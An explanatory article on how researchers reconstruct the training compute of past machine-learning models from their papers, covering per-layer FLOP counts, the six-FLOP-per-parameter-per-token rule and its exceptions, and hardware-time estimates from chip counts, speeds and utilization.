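# Reconstructing the training compute of past AI models from their papers

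## What training compute is and why it has to be reconstructed

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Along with the size of the model and the amount of data, it is one of the usual measures of how big a training project was. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the training compute of the perceptron, a simple learning machine from 1958, at about 7 × 10^5 operations and that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, at up to 3 × 10^25. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

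For most older neural networks, the developers did not publish the training compute. Other people worked it out later from whatever the paper mentioned, such as the network's layers, the number of training images, the make of the chips, or a remark that training took five or six days.

### What happens in a training run

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and training means adjusting them until the outputs are right. For a network that sorts photographs into categories, an example is one photograph with its correct label. In the forward pass, the computer runs the photograph through the network to get a guess. In the backward pass, it works backward from the error in the guess to calculate how each weight should change to reduce it.

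Computers usually process a group of examples, called a batch, then combine the changes calculated from them into a single update to the weights, called a step. A pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. With a million photographs and batches of 500, an epoch takes 2,000 steps. Ten epochs take 20,000 steps and cover 10 million examples, counting repeats.

That last number is the one an estimator wants. There are two ways to get it from a paper: epochs times the size of the dataset, or steps times the size of the batch. If the authors left out one number from each pair, neither way works, and someone has to guess. (For language models, estimators usually count tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in place of photographs.)

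### The units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and describes the speed of a chip. Authors often write both as "FLOPS", so readers have to work out which one they mean.

Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of multiplying an input by a weight and adding the result to a running sum. This pair of operations is called a multiply-add, and it equals two FLOP. Many vision papers and some operation-counting tools count it as one "FLOP", so a reader who takes their figures as true FLOP counts gets half the correct total. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, points out that chip makers generally use the two-FLOP convention when they state speeds. Anyone comparing a network's arithmetic with a chip's speed therefore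 has to use it too.

Papers often report large totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI (2018) compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. GPT-4's 3 × 10^25 FLOP is about 350,000 petaflop/s-days. Some authors round the unit up to 10^20 FLOP, which is 16 percent too high, a small error compared with the other uncertainties.

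### Two routes to a total

An operation count starts from the network and the data. The estimator takes the FLOP in a forward pass for one example, multiplies by three to include the backward pass, and multiplies again by the number of examples processed:

C = 3 × F × N × E

Here C is the training compute, F the FLOP in one forward pass, N the number of examples in the dataset and E the number of epochs. The formula multiplies by three because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. For each layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and it needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Epoch AI calls the formula a heuristic, and some architectures depart from it.

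A hardware-time estimate ignores the network and looks at the machines:

C = n × t × p × u

In this formula, n is the number of chips, t is the training time in seconds, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and u is the utilization, the share of peak speed that the run achieved. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so u is always below one. Few papers include it, so anyone estimating the compute usually has to assume a value.

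Suppose a paper describes a small network with 2,000 inputs, a middle layer of 4,000 units and 500 outputs, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. It has 2,000 × 4,000 + 4,000 × 500 = 10 million connections. Each connection needs one multiply-add in the forward pass, so F is 20 million FLOP. With the million examples and ten epochs from above, the operation count is:

C = 3 × (2 × 10^7) × 10^6 × 10 = 6 × 10^14 FLOP

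Now suppose the authors also mention that training took 18 minutes on two chips, each with a peak speed of 10^12 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 33 percent, the hardware-time estimate is:

C = 2 × 1,080 × 10^12 × 0.33 ≈ 7.1 × 10^14 FLOP

The second figure is 19 percent higher than the first. The count made no use of the chips and the other estimate made no use of the network, so a result this close is decent evidence that neither contains a gross mistake. The count can also be compared with what the chips could have done. At peak speed the two chips could have performed 2.16 × 10^15 FLOP in 18 minutes. The count of 6 × 10^14 is 28 percent of that, which is a believable implied utilization. A result of 140 percent would mean that the count, the reported time or the stated speed of the chips was wrong.

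The same check is occasionally possible for real models. Epoch AI's *Records* works through Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023 and documented unusually well. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token (two for the forward pass, four for the backward pass), that comes to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The hardware method multiplies 1,720,320 chip-hours, converted to seconds, by a peak speed of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 40 percent, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

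When there is enough information to use both routes, estimators tend to trust the operation count more because it doesn't require guessing utilization. Often there is enough information for only one route, or only some of the information each route needs.

### Why anyone needs totals for old models

Researchers reconstruct the training compute of past models mainly to measure progress in algorithms separately from progress in hardware and spending. If a newer model reaches the same score as an older one with a tenth of the compute, then training has become ten times more efficient. Calculating that ratio requires a compute figure for the older model.

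*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) calculated the training compute of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, by training the network again and multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images and epochs. It found that by 2019 a network could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, which corresponds to a halving of the requirement every 16 months. Retraining a model is more direct than working from the old paper, but it is only possible where the data are public and the training is affordable. Most people could not retrain a large company's translation system that was trained on private data with dozens of chips.

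Later studies depend more heavily on existing records. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one capability scale, takes the first model at a given level that has a compute figure as the baseline, and looks for later models that reached that level with less compute. Gaps in the records distort this comparison in a way that is easy to overlook. If nobody has estimated the compute of the model that came first, a later and perhaps more efficient one becomes the baseline, which changes the measured efficiency gain.

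Estimates of the overall rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times less compute per year for equal performance, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. Inaccurate compute totals for old models are only one possible reason for the spread. The rate matters in practice because some proposals would have governments monitor training runs above a set amount of compute, and that threshold has to come down as training becomes more efficient.

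### The history of the estimates

Both routes come from *AI and Compute*, the 2018 post in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the compute behind well-known AI results. They counted operations for most of the papers and fell back on chip time for "a significant minority", usually assuming 33 percent utilization. Where they could, they did both. In most cases they also checked with the papers' authors, which is reassuring, but some of their figures may therefore rest on unpublished details. They concluded that the compute in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 and was doubling every 3.4 months. A 2019 addendum added estimates going back to 1959, which were meant only to get the order of magnitude right.

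That trend was based on 15 systems. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, applied the same two methods to 123 systems and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. Either the longer period they covered or their decision to treat the very largest models as a separate trend was enough to explain the difference, and they did not attribute it to errors in OpenAI's individual totals.

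Their dataset grew into the main public database of training compute, which Epoch AI maintains. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives its size as 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, while Epoch AI's page on its records gives a higher count, 3,731. Of those 3,731 models, 1,429 (38 percent) have a figure for training compute. Coverage is thin for 2010 to 2018, when deep learning took off, with 131 language models and 152 vision models.

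The same records show how often the ingredients of an estimate are missing.

| Item | Needed for | Models with an entry (of 3,731) |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Operation count | 809 (22%) |
| Batch size | Operation count, if only steps are known | 251 (7%) |
| Type of chip | Hardware-time estimate | 1,199 (32%) |
| Number of chips | Hardware-time estimate | 860 (23%) |
| Training time | Hardware-time estimate | 558 (15%) |
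| Utilization | Hardware-time estimate | 63 (2%) |

An empty field can mean either that the authors left out the information or that nobody at Epoch AI has filled it in. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the 123-system study, already mentioned that authors often left out the hardware or the training time, and that the team sometimes had to guess the chip from the year of publication.

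*Please Report Your Compute*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, looked at the papers that won awards or honorable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021 and found that none gave its compute in unambiguous terms such as a FLOP count. It asks authors to publish the total number of FLOP and treats training time plus hardware as "not an acceptable substitute". It concedes that authors have an excuse, because the tools for counting operations during a run sometimes count too many or too few, so it asks the makers of the standard programming frameworks to build in a reliable counter.

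Reporting has improved since. Chiu's *Position* reports that 57.3 percent of a sample of 1,000 papers from the ICML conference of 2025 included some compute information, compared with 17 percent of a sample of 100 from NeurIPS 2019. That information need not include a FLOP total. The computer-vision conference CVPR introduced a compute reporting form for its 2026 papers, but it publishes only anonymized, aggregated results, which can't supply a total for any particular model. New reporting rules also don't fill the gaps in older papers, such as those from 2014.

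### What the total includes

Researchers seldom train a model just once. They try different numbers of layers and different settings, some runs fail, and the paper describes the version that worked. From here on, training compute means only the compute used in the final training run, the one that produced the published model. If researchers had made thirty trial runs of the same length before training the invented network above, they would have used 31 times as much compute in total, but the training compute would still be 6 × 10^14 FLOP.

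Sevilla and colleagues also counted only the final training run, because papers rarely mention the others. *Please Report Your Compute* likewise recommends the final run as the primary figure, though it grants that counting the earlier experiments would be more rigorous. When developers first train a model on a large general dataset and then adapt it to a task on a smaller one, Epoch AI recommends including the first stage, called pre-training, which usually involves most of the arithmetic.

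Some projects fit the convention badly. In Google's Neural Architecture Search project, a program proposed network designs and trained each one to see how well it did. OpenAI counted all 12,800 networks and got 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. The same inputs give 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP for a single network (50 epochs × 50,000 images × 10^10 multiply-adds × 2 × 3). The smaller figure is the compute needed to retrain one finished design, while the larger one includes the search that discovered it. Which figure is used also affects measured efficiency. Hernandez and Brown name architecture search as one cause of the 44-fold efficiency gain they measured, but their totals cover only the training of each finished design, so part of the apparent saving may be compute that the search had already used.

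## Counting operations from the architecture and the data

An operation count starts with F, the FLOP in one forward pass. Some papers state this number, but otherwise the estimator has to calculate it layer by layer from the description of the network. This is manageable because a few layer types account for nearly all the arithmetic, and each has a short formula.

### The forward pass, layer by layer

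In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. With N inputs and M outputs, each output is a sum of N products, so the layer performs N × M multiply-adds, or 2NM FLOP. The layer also adds a constant to each output and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero, which takes roughly 2M more FLOP. Estimators ignore these extra operations, which add 8,000 FLOP to 16 million in the 2,000-to-4,000 layer of the invented network above.

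Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a picture. The picture is a grid of H × W points with C numbers at each point (three for a color photograph). A filter covers a patch of K × K points and all C numbers at each, so applying it once takes K² × C multiply-adds and produces one output number. If the layer has D filters and applies each of them at H' × W' positions, the forward pass takes:

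2 × K² × C × D × H' × W' FLOP

Here C is a number of channels, not the training compute. The number of filter positions depends on the stride S, the number of points the filter moves at a time, and the padding P, the width of the border of zeros around the picture. H' is (H − K + 2P)/S + 1, rounded down, and W' is calculated the same way from W.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a version of the 2018 analysis of compute trends, uses DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games, as a small example. DQN's first layer applies 16 filters of 8 × 8 to an 84 × 84 image with three channels. With a stride of 4, each filter is applied at 20 × 20 positions, so the layer performs 20 × 20 × 3 × 16 × 8 × 8 = 1.23 million multiply-adds, or 2.46 million FLOP. The layer has only 3,072 weights but uses each one 400 times per image.

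Before 2017, most language and speech models used recurrent layers, which read a sequence one element at a time and feed their output back in at the next step. The best-known kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory). At each step, it passes N new inputs and its M outputs from the previous step through four separate sets of weights. Three sets control how much old information the layer keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it outputs, and the fourth produces the new information. Each set amounts to a fully connected layer from N + M inputs to M outputs, so one step takes 4 × 2 × (N + M) × M = 8(N + M)M FLOP. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that is 16 million FLOP per word, or 320 million for a 20-word sentence.

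The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, replaces recurrence with attention, which lets the network combine information from all the tokens in a sequence at once. Suppose the model represents each token by d numbers (d is the model's width) and the sequence has L tokens. For each token, an attention layer does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's d numbers by three weight matrices of size d × d. The results are the token's query, key and value. This takes 6d² FLOP.
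2. It compares the query with the keys of all L tokens, which takes 2Ld FLOP.
3. It uses the results to form a weighted average of the L values, which takes another 2Ld FLOP.
4. It multiplies the average by a fourth d × d matrix, which takes 2d² FLOP.

Attention takes a total of 8d² + 4Ld FLOP per token, and the 4Ld term involves no weights. Two fully connected layers normally follow, going from d numbers to 4d and back, and add 16d² FLOP per token.

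This table shortens the one in Epoch AI's tutorial and simplifies attention to a single width. The last row covers the lookup table that a language model uses to find the numbers representing each word.

| Layer | Weights | Forward-pass FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, N inputs to M outputs | NM | 2NM |
| Convolution, D filters of K × K × C | K²CD | 2K²CDH'W' |
| Simple recurrent layer | (N + M)M | 2(N + M)M per step |
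| LSTM | 4(N + M)M | 8(N + M)M per step |
| Attention, width d, L tokens | 4d² | 8d² + 4Ld per token |
| Word embedding, V words of d numbers | Vd | 0 |

### Why the backward pass takes twice as much

A fully connected layer shows where the formula's factor of three comes from. In the backward pass, the layer receives M numbers, one for each output, that measure how the error depends on that output.

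The backward pass through a layer with N inputs and M outputs takes 4NM FLOP per example, twice as many as the forward pass. Half of these are used to calculate the gradient for each weight, which is how the error depends on that weight. The computer multiplies the gradient for the weight's output by the weight's input and adds the product to a running sum over the batch, which takes two FLOP for each of the NM weights. The other half are used to calculate the gradient for each input. The computer multiplies each of the M output gradients by the weight connecting that output to the input and adds up the products, which takes 2M FLOP for each of the N inputs.

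Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI worked out in 2021 when this 2:1 ratio does not hold. In the first layer, for example, the ratio is 1:1, because there is no earlier layer to pass anything back to, so the computer can skip the calculation for the inputs.

In a shallow network this can matter a good deal. The invented network from the previous section has 8 million of its 10 million connections in the first layer. Its forward pass takes 16 million FLOP in the first layer and 4 million in the second, and its backward pass takes 16 million in the first and 8 million in the second. The total is 44 million FLOP per example, whereas multiplying the forward pass by three gives 60 million. The training total falls from 6 × 10^14 to 4.4 × 10^14 FLOP. The difference is smaller in most networks of interest, which have many layers and only a small share of the work in the first.

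Very small batches are the other exception. Training updates every weight after each batch, and in the simplest method this takes two FLOP per weight, regardless of batch size. With one example per batch, the update takes as much arithmetic as the forward pass through a fully connected layer, and the ratio rises to 3:1. With 100 examples, it is 2.01:1. The popular Adam method takes about 18 FLOP per weight, which gives a ratio of 11:1 for a batch of one and 2.02:1 for a batch of 500. Convolutional layers use each weight so many times per picture that the update barely changes the ratio at any batch size.

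Hobbhahn and Sevilla checked the theory by measuring small networks with a profiler, a program that records what a computer does while other software runs. As the batches grew, a network with nearly all its weights in the first layer approached 1:1, while one with a single input, and so almost no weights in the first layer, went from 3:1 to 2:1. The results for ResNets, a family of deep image networks, were less consistent, which they attributed to operations the profiler missed. They didn't rule out a mistake, but the 2:1 ratio for ordinary deep networks follows from the algebra anyway.

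An estimator can count the operations of a network trained with dropout as if it had none. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero for each example, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. In common implementations, the computer still carries out the whole matrix multiplication with zeros among the numbers, so turning off half the units doesn't halve the arithmetic. Epoch AI looked at how the TensorFlow framework implements dropout and concluded that it slightly increases the work, because the computer has to multiply the units by zero. For the 4,000 middle units of the invented network, that adds 4,000 multiplications to a forward pass of 20 million FLOP.

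### Correcting a published example

Epoch AI's tutorial adds up the operations in each layer of an invented network that classifies short sequences of images, and the published total is about 700 times too high. Each sequence has an average of 20 images, which are 400 × 400 with five channels. A convolutional layer processes every image with 16 filters of 5 × 5 × 5, at a stride of 2 and a padding of 2. An LSTM with 256 outputs then processes the results in order. At the end of the sequence, a fully connected layer turns the LSTM's output into ten numbers. Training lasts ten epochs of 100 batches, with 128 sequences in each batch.

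The tutorial calculates the convolution's forward pass as:

2 × H² × W² × C × D / S² = 2 × 400² × 400² × 5 × 16 / 4 = 1.024 × 10^12 FLOP

This squares the height and width of the image, which should each appear once, and leaves out the size of the filters. The tutorial's own layer table has the correct formula. The filters fit in 200 × 200 positions, so the result should be:

2 × 5² × 5 × 16 × 200 × 200 = 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP

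The published figure is too high by a factor of 6,400, which is 400 × 400 divided by 5 × 5.

The mistake also obscures the fact that the LSTM accounts for most of the computation. The convolution turns each image into 200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 numbers, all of which go into the LSTM, so one LSTM step takes 8 × (640,000 + 256) × 256 ≈ 1.31 × 10^9 FLOP. This is eight times as much as the convolution takes, but the tutorial leaves it out of the total because it is tiny next to 10^12. The last layer is negligible, at 5,120 FLOP per sequence.

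With both parts included, the training compute is:

(1.6 × 10^8 + 1.31 × 10^9) × 3 × 10 × 100 × 128 × 20 ≈ 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP

The tutorial has 7.86 × 10^18. (Strictly, the convolution is a first layer, so its backward pass takes only as much as its forward pass. That lowers the corrected total to 1.09 × 10^16, a difference of 4 percent.)

The same tutorial has a smaller inconsistency. The main text multiplies the forward pass by 3, while the appendix on recurrent models multiplies it by 3.5. The appendix on dropout puts the backward-to-forward ratio at 2.5, which also gives a multiplier of 3.5, so the 3.5 is probably left over from an earlier draft. Using 3.5 would raise the corrected total to 1.32 × 10^16, but the derivation above supports 3.

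Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, still had the wrong convolution formula in its layer table in May 2026. Anyone who applied the formula to a 224 × 224 picture with 3 × 3 filters would overcount by a factor of more than 5,000. With a real model, a comparison with the hardware would reveal the error at once, because the chips would have had to run at a thousand times their peak speed or more.

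### Six FLOP per parameter per token

For Transformers, estimators rarely add up layers. One Transformer layer has 4d² weights in the attention part and 8d² in the fully connected block, 12d² in all. Leaving aside the comparisons between tokens, its forward pass takes 8d² + 16d² = 24d² FLOP per token, exactly two for each weight. The backward pass takes four more. Hence the rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

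Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, their study of how language model performance depends on size, data and compute. The rule has since become standard. It is convenient because it reduces the whole architecture to one number that developers usually publish.

The rule agrees closely with detailed counts. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counts operations layer by layer for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Its totals are 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's estimates.

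"Tokens" means tokens processed, counting repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act, give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. That makes about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset instead would make the estimate too low by a factor of 164.

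The rule also leaves out recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide How To Scale Your Model, estimates that storing them all would take 84 terabytes of memory for a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and batches of 4 million tokens. To save memory, developers often discard some of the results and recalculate them when needed. If they repeated the entire forward pass, the chips would perform eight FLOP per parameter per token. The European Commission lets companies leave these repeats out, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does so in its account of how efficiently training ran. This convention is sensible for comparing models, but an operation count that follows it can be lower than the number of operations the chips performed.

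### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that each parameter takes part in one multiply-add per token. This is far from true of convolutional layers, which reuse each weight at many positions. For DQN's first layer, doubling the number of weights gives 6,144 FLOP, but the layer's forward pass takes 2.46 million. Epoch AI therefore recommends a more general version of the rule, which estimates the forward pass as twice the number of *connections*, counting a shared weight once for every place it is used. The number of connections per token roughly equals the number of weights in a Transformer or an LSTM, but in an image network the estimator has to count connections layer by layer, as with AlexNet below.

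#### Embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of d numbers by looking it up in a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. The numbers in this embedding table are parameters, and there can be many of them, but looking up a row takes no multiplication. At the end of the model, an output layer calculates a score for every vocabulary entry. It has as many weights as the embedding table and uses all of them for every token. Some models use the same weights for the embedding table and the output layer, in which case the total parameter count correctly includes those weights once.

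Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings from their parameter count because this gave cleaner trends, and they excluded the output layer's arithmetic along with them. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows how much this matters for small models. The smallest model in that study has three layers, a width of 96 and a vocabulary of 50,432. The parameter count that goes into the rule could be any of these:

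| What the count includes | Parameters |
|---|---|
| The three layers only | 0.33 million |
| The layers and the output layer | 5.17 million |
| The layers, the output layer and the embedding table | 10.0 million |

The last figure is the second plus 96 × 50,432. Only 5.17 million is right for the rule, and the other two would make the total 94 percent too low or almost double the correct value. For a model of 902 million parameters, leaving out the output layer lowers the total by only 8 percent. Kaplan's group excluded embeddings from its parameter and compute counts, while Hoffmann's used totals, as Pearce and Song (2024) point out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* identifies the missing output layer as one of the main reasons the two groups disagreed about how large a model to train with a given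 amount of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported that for small models, their full operation count agrees closely with the estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. This agreement seems to depend on leaving out the output layer. Their 73-million-parameter model has ten layers and a width of 640. Assuming sequences of 2,048 tokens, each layer takes 24 × 640² + 4 × 2,048 × 640 ≈ 15.1 million FLOP per token in the forward pass. Ten layers take 151 million, or 452 million with the backward pass. That is 1.03 times 6 × 73 million, the ratio they published, although the method they describe includes the embeddings and the output layer. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the output layer adds 2 × 640 × 32,000 ≈ 41 million FLOP to the forward pass and raises the ratio to 1.31. Including it makes little difference for their larger models.

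The same question comes up with Google's 2014 sequence-to-sequence translation system. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts the output layer and leaves out the embedding table. This is the sensible answer and, judging from that report, current practice appears to have settled on it.

#### Long sequences

The comparisons between tokens involve no parameters, so the rule leaves them out. For a sequence of length L and a model of width d, they take 4Ld FLOP per token in each layer, while the weights take 24d². The ratio is L/(6d), so the omission is proportionally larger for long sequences and narrow models.

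Models that predict the next token compare each token only with earlier ones, about half the sequence on average, so the ratio falls to L/12d. This ratio is small when the model's width is far greater than one-twelfth of the sequence length. Kaplan and colleagues left the comparisons out because most of their models met this condition. Hoffmann's group counted the full sequence, which doubles this part of the total.

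For many models, the arithmetic for comparing tokens is small enough to leave out. It came to between 10 and 21 percent in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, with sequences of 2,048 tokens, and to about 2 percent in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a model that compares tokens only within the same document. In narrow models it can be much larger. *Don't be lazy* (2025) includes a model with 63 layers and a width of 256. It has 49.8 million parameters without embeddings and trained on 1.5 billion tokens, so the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP. The detailed count is 1.25 × 10^18, nearly three times as much. The reported steps and batch size imply sequences of about 2,048 tokens, eight times the width. By the L/6d formula, where L is the sequence length and d the width, the comparisons take a third more arithmetic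 than all the weights in the layers.

The European Commission gets this condition wrong. Its guidelines recommend the rule for "some dense large language models", and a footnote defines a model as large if its number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Kaplan's condition applies to the model's width instead. For an input of 120,000 tokens, a model needs well over 10,000 parameters to meet the footnote's definition, and practically any language model has that many. A model with a width of 8,192 trained entirely on sequences of that length would easily qualify, but the comparisons would take 120,000 / (12 × 8,192) ≈ 1.2 times as much arithmetic as the weights. The rule would then give less than half the true total, whereas the Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30 percent. In practice, developers may use such long sequences for only part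 of the training, which would make the error smaller.

#### Sparsely activated models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many fully connected blocks, called experts, and a small network selects a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the estimate should count only the active parameters. The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of the 128 experts in each layer, and *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) includes only those eight in its operation count. As its name indicates, the model has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, so using the total would make the estimate about ten times too high.

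### Why software counters go wrong

Several programs count operations automatically, which is easier than counting by hand, but they differ in what they count. The widely used counter fvcore counts a multiply-add as one flop, and its documentation includes the warning that "Flop is not a well-defined concept." A contributor to the PyTorch forum thread *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter* noticed that the counter discussed there also counted a multiply-add as one.

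Hobbhahn compared several tools for counting operations on 13 image networks. The tools that handle only the forward pass generally gave similar results. NVIDIA's profiler was supposed to cover the backward pass too, but it recorded some operations as zero and counted others more than once. In VGG13, it counted one operation 16 times. Its FLOP count per image also changed with the batch size, which should be impossible. For MobileNet and EfficientNet, two networks designed to need little compute, the results implied that the chip ran at less than 4 percent of its peak speed, and Hobbhahn suspected that this was a profiler error too.

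Those tests are several years old, but newer counters have similar trouble, mainly with unusual architectures. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports two errors in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large language models. In one mixture-of-experts model, the experts worked on compressed lists of 512 numbers, but the counter used the full 2,048 and overstated the FLOP about threefold. In another model, which mixed several types of layers, the counter counted every layer as ordinary attention plus a fully connected block. Its total implied a utilization of 24.5 percent, while a separate measurement gave 15.6 percent. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) had to add its own formulas to PyTorch's counter for operations that the counter missed or modeled poorly.

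A profiler also has to run during training, so it can't recover the total for a model trained in 2014. The forward-only tools are more useful for old models. If the paper describes the architecture fully, someone can rebuild the network in code without training it, count the forward pass for one example, double the result if the tool counts each multiply-add as one operation, and multiply by three. The number of examples still has to come from the paper.

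## Estimating operations from chips and training time

Some papers leave out too much about the network or the data for an operation count but do mention the hardware and the training time. The estimator can then use the hardware-time formula:

C = n × t × p × u

The paper usually gives the number of chips, n, and the training time, t. If the paper names the chip, the estimator can look up its peak speed, p, in the manufacturer's data sheet. The estimator usually has to guess the utilization, u.

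### Chips and time

Many authors multiply the number of chips by the training time and report the result in GPU-days. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that most researchers use to train networks.) Four GPUs running for five days make 20 GPU-days.

The number of chips and the peak speed have to refer to the same unit. The formula in Epoch AI's tutorial has "# of cores" for n, which is confusing because chip makers use "core" for the small arithmetic units inside a chip. The V100, a GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2017, has 5,120 of them, and its stated speed is for all of them together. Some products also contain more than one chip, such as NVIDIA's K80 card, which has two. Papers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips, don't always make clear what they counted as one TPU.

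Reported times often include interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's 405-billion-parameter language model on up to 16,384 GPUs, although useful training still took up more than 90 percent of the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a run in which utilization was 21 percent during steady training but averaged 18 percent when the slow steps after restarts were included. Applying 21 percent to the whole period would overestimate the operations by a sixth. This error is probably smaller for older models, since a run on one or two GPUs has fewer parts that can fail.

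Some published chip-hours are no use for estimating compute because they came from a compute estimate. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, needed chip-hours to work out training costs. They note that one can get these by dividing a model's training compute by the speed its chips achieved. Multiplying the result by the same speed just gives the original compute estimate. The paper puts the uncertainty in its chip-hours at a factor of three.

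### Peak speed and number formats

For ordinary arithmetic, a GPU's peak speed is its number of cores times its clock speed times two, because each core can finish one multiply-add (two operations) per clock cycle. The V100 has 5,120 cores, and *Predicting the Computational Cost of Deep Learning Models* (Justus, Brennan and colleagues, 2018) lists its clock speed as 1,455 MHz. Its peak is therefore 5,120 × 1.455 × 10^9 × 2 ≈ 1.49 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or about 15 teraFLOP/s. The result depends on which clock speed one uses. For the older K40, the paper's table gives 5.0 teraFLOP/s at the chip's boosted clock speed, while OpenAI used 4.2.

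The number format makes a much bigger difference. The 15 teraFLOP/s figure is for FP32, which stores each number in 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, which makes the numbers less precise but lets the chip process them faster. In FP16, the V100 reaches about 28 teraFLOP/s with its ordinary cores and 125 with its tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices.

MedBERT, a model for medical data, shows what happens when a paper doesn't state the format. Its developers trained it on one V100 for a week, or 604,800 seconds, but did not report the format or whether they used the tensor cores. At an assumed utilization of 30 percent, the possible totals are:

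| Assumed arithmetic | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 15 | 2.7 × 10^18 |
| FP16, ordinary cores | 28 | 5.1 × 10^18 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 125 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at up to fourfold. The two FP16 speeds differ by a similar factor, 4.5, but the first and last rows differ by a factor of 8.4. The fourfold figure may still be reasonable, because a program poorly suited to the tensor cores will achieve a smaller share of their higher peak speed. For example, some dimensions of the network may have to be multiples of eight to suit the tensor cores. Epoch AI's tutorial suggests using either the ordinary FP16 speed or a lower utilization if there is no sign that the developers designed the network for tensor cores.

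The tutorial also has rules for guessing the number format. For work from before 2019, the rule is to assume FP32. For later models, the guess depends on the software's default settings and who did the training. A company that trains a large model has a strong financial reason to use the fastest format, while most of the PhD students Epoch AI asked had made little effort to optimize their runs.

A wrong peak speed can produce a believable result by accident. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, estimates how long OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3. It uses a total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and 10,000 V100s running at 28 teraFLOP/s each, which gives 13 days, close to the 14.8 days in Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. But 28 teraFLOP/s is the V100's peak without tensor cores, and the calculation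 assumes that the chips reached all of it. The peak with tensor cores is 125 teraFLOP/s, and the chips achieved 24.6, so the two errors nearly cancel.

Newer data sheets can also mislead, because NVIDIA advertises "sparse" speeds, which are twice the speed for ordinary training and apply only if many of the weights are zero in a particular pattern. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) starts from NVIDIA's figure of 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a system with 72 GPUs, divides by 72, and halves the result to get 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. The paper also expresses the utilization of runs in a 4-bit format as a share of the BF16 peak. Multiplying that percentage by the chip's 4-bit peak would give far too high a total, so an estimate has to use the same peak speed that the utilization is based on.

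### When the paper does not name the chip

If the authors don't name the GPU and nothing else gives it away, Epoch AI's tutorial suggests using the average peak speed of the hardware in other papers from that year. These are some of its averages, in teraFLOP/s:

| Year | FP32 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.58 | – |
| 2014 | 3.35 | – |
| 2015 | 4.96 | 9.43 |
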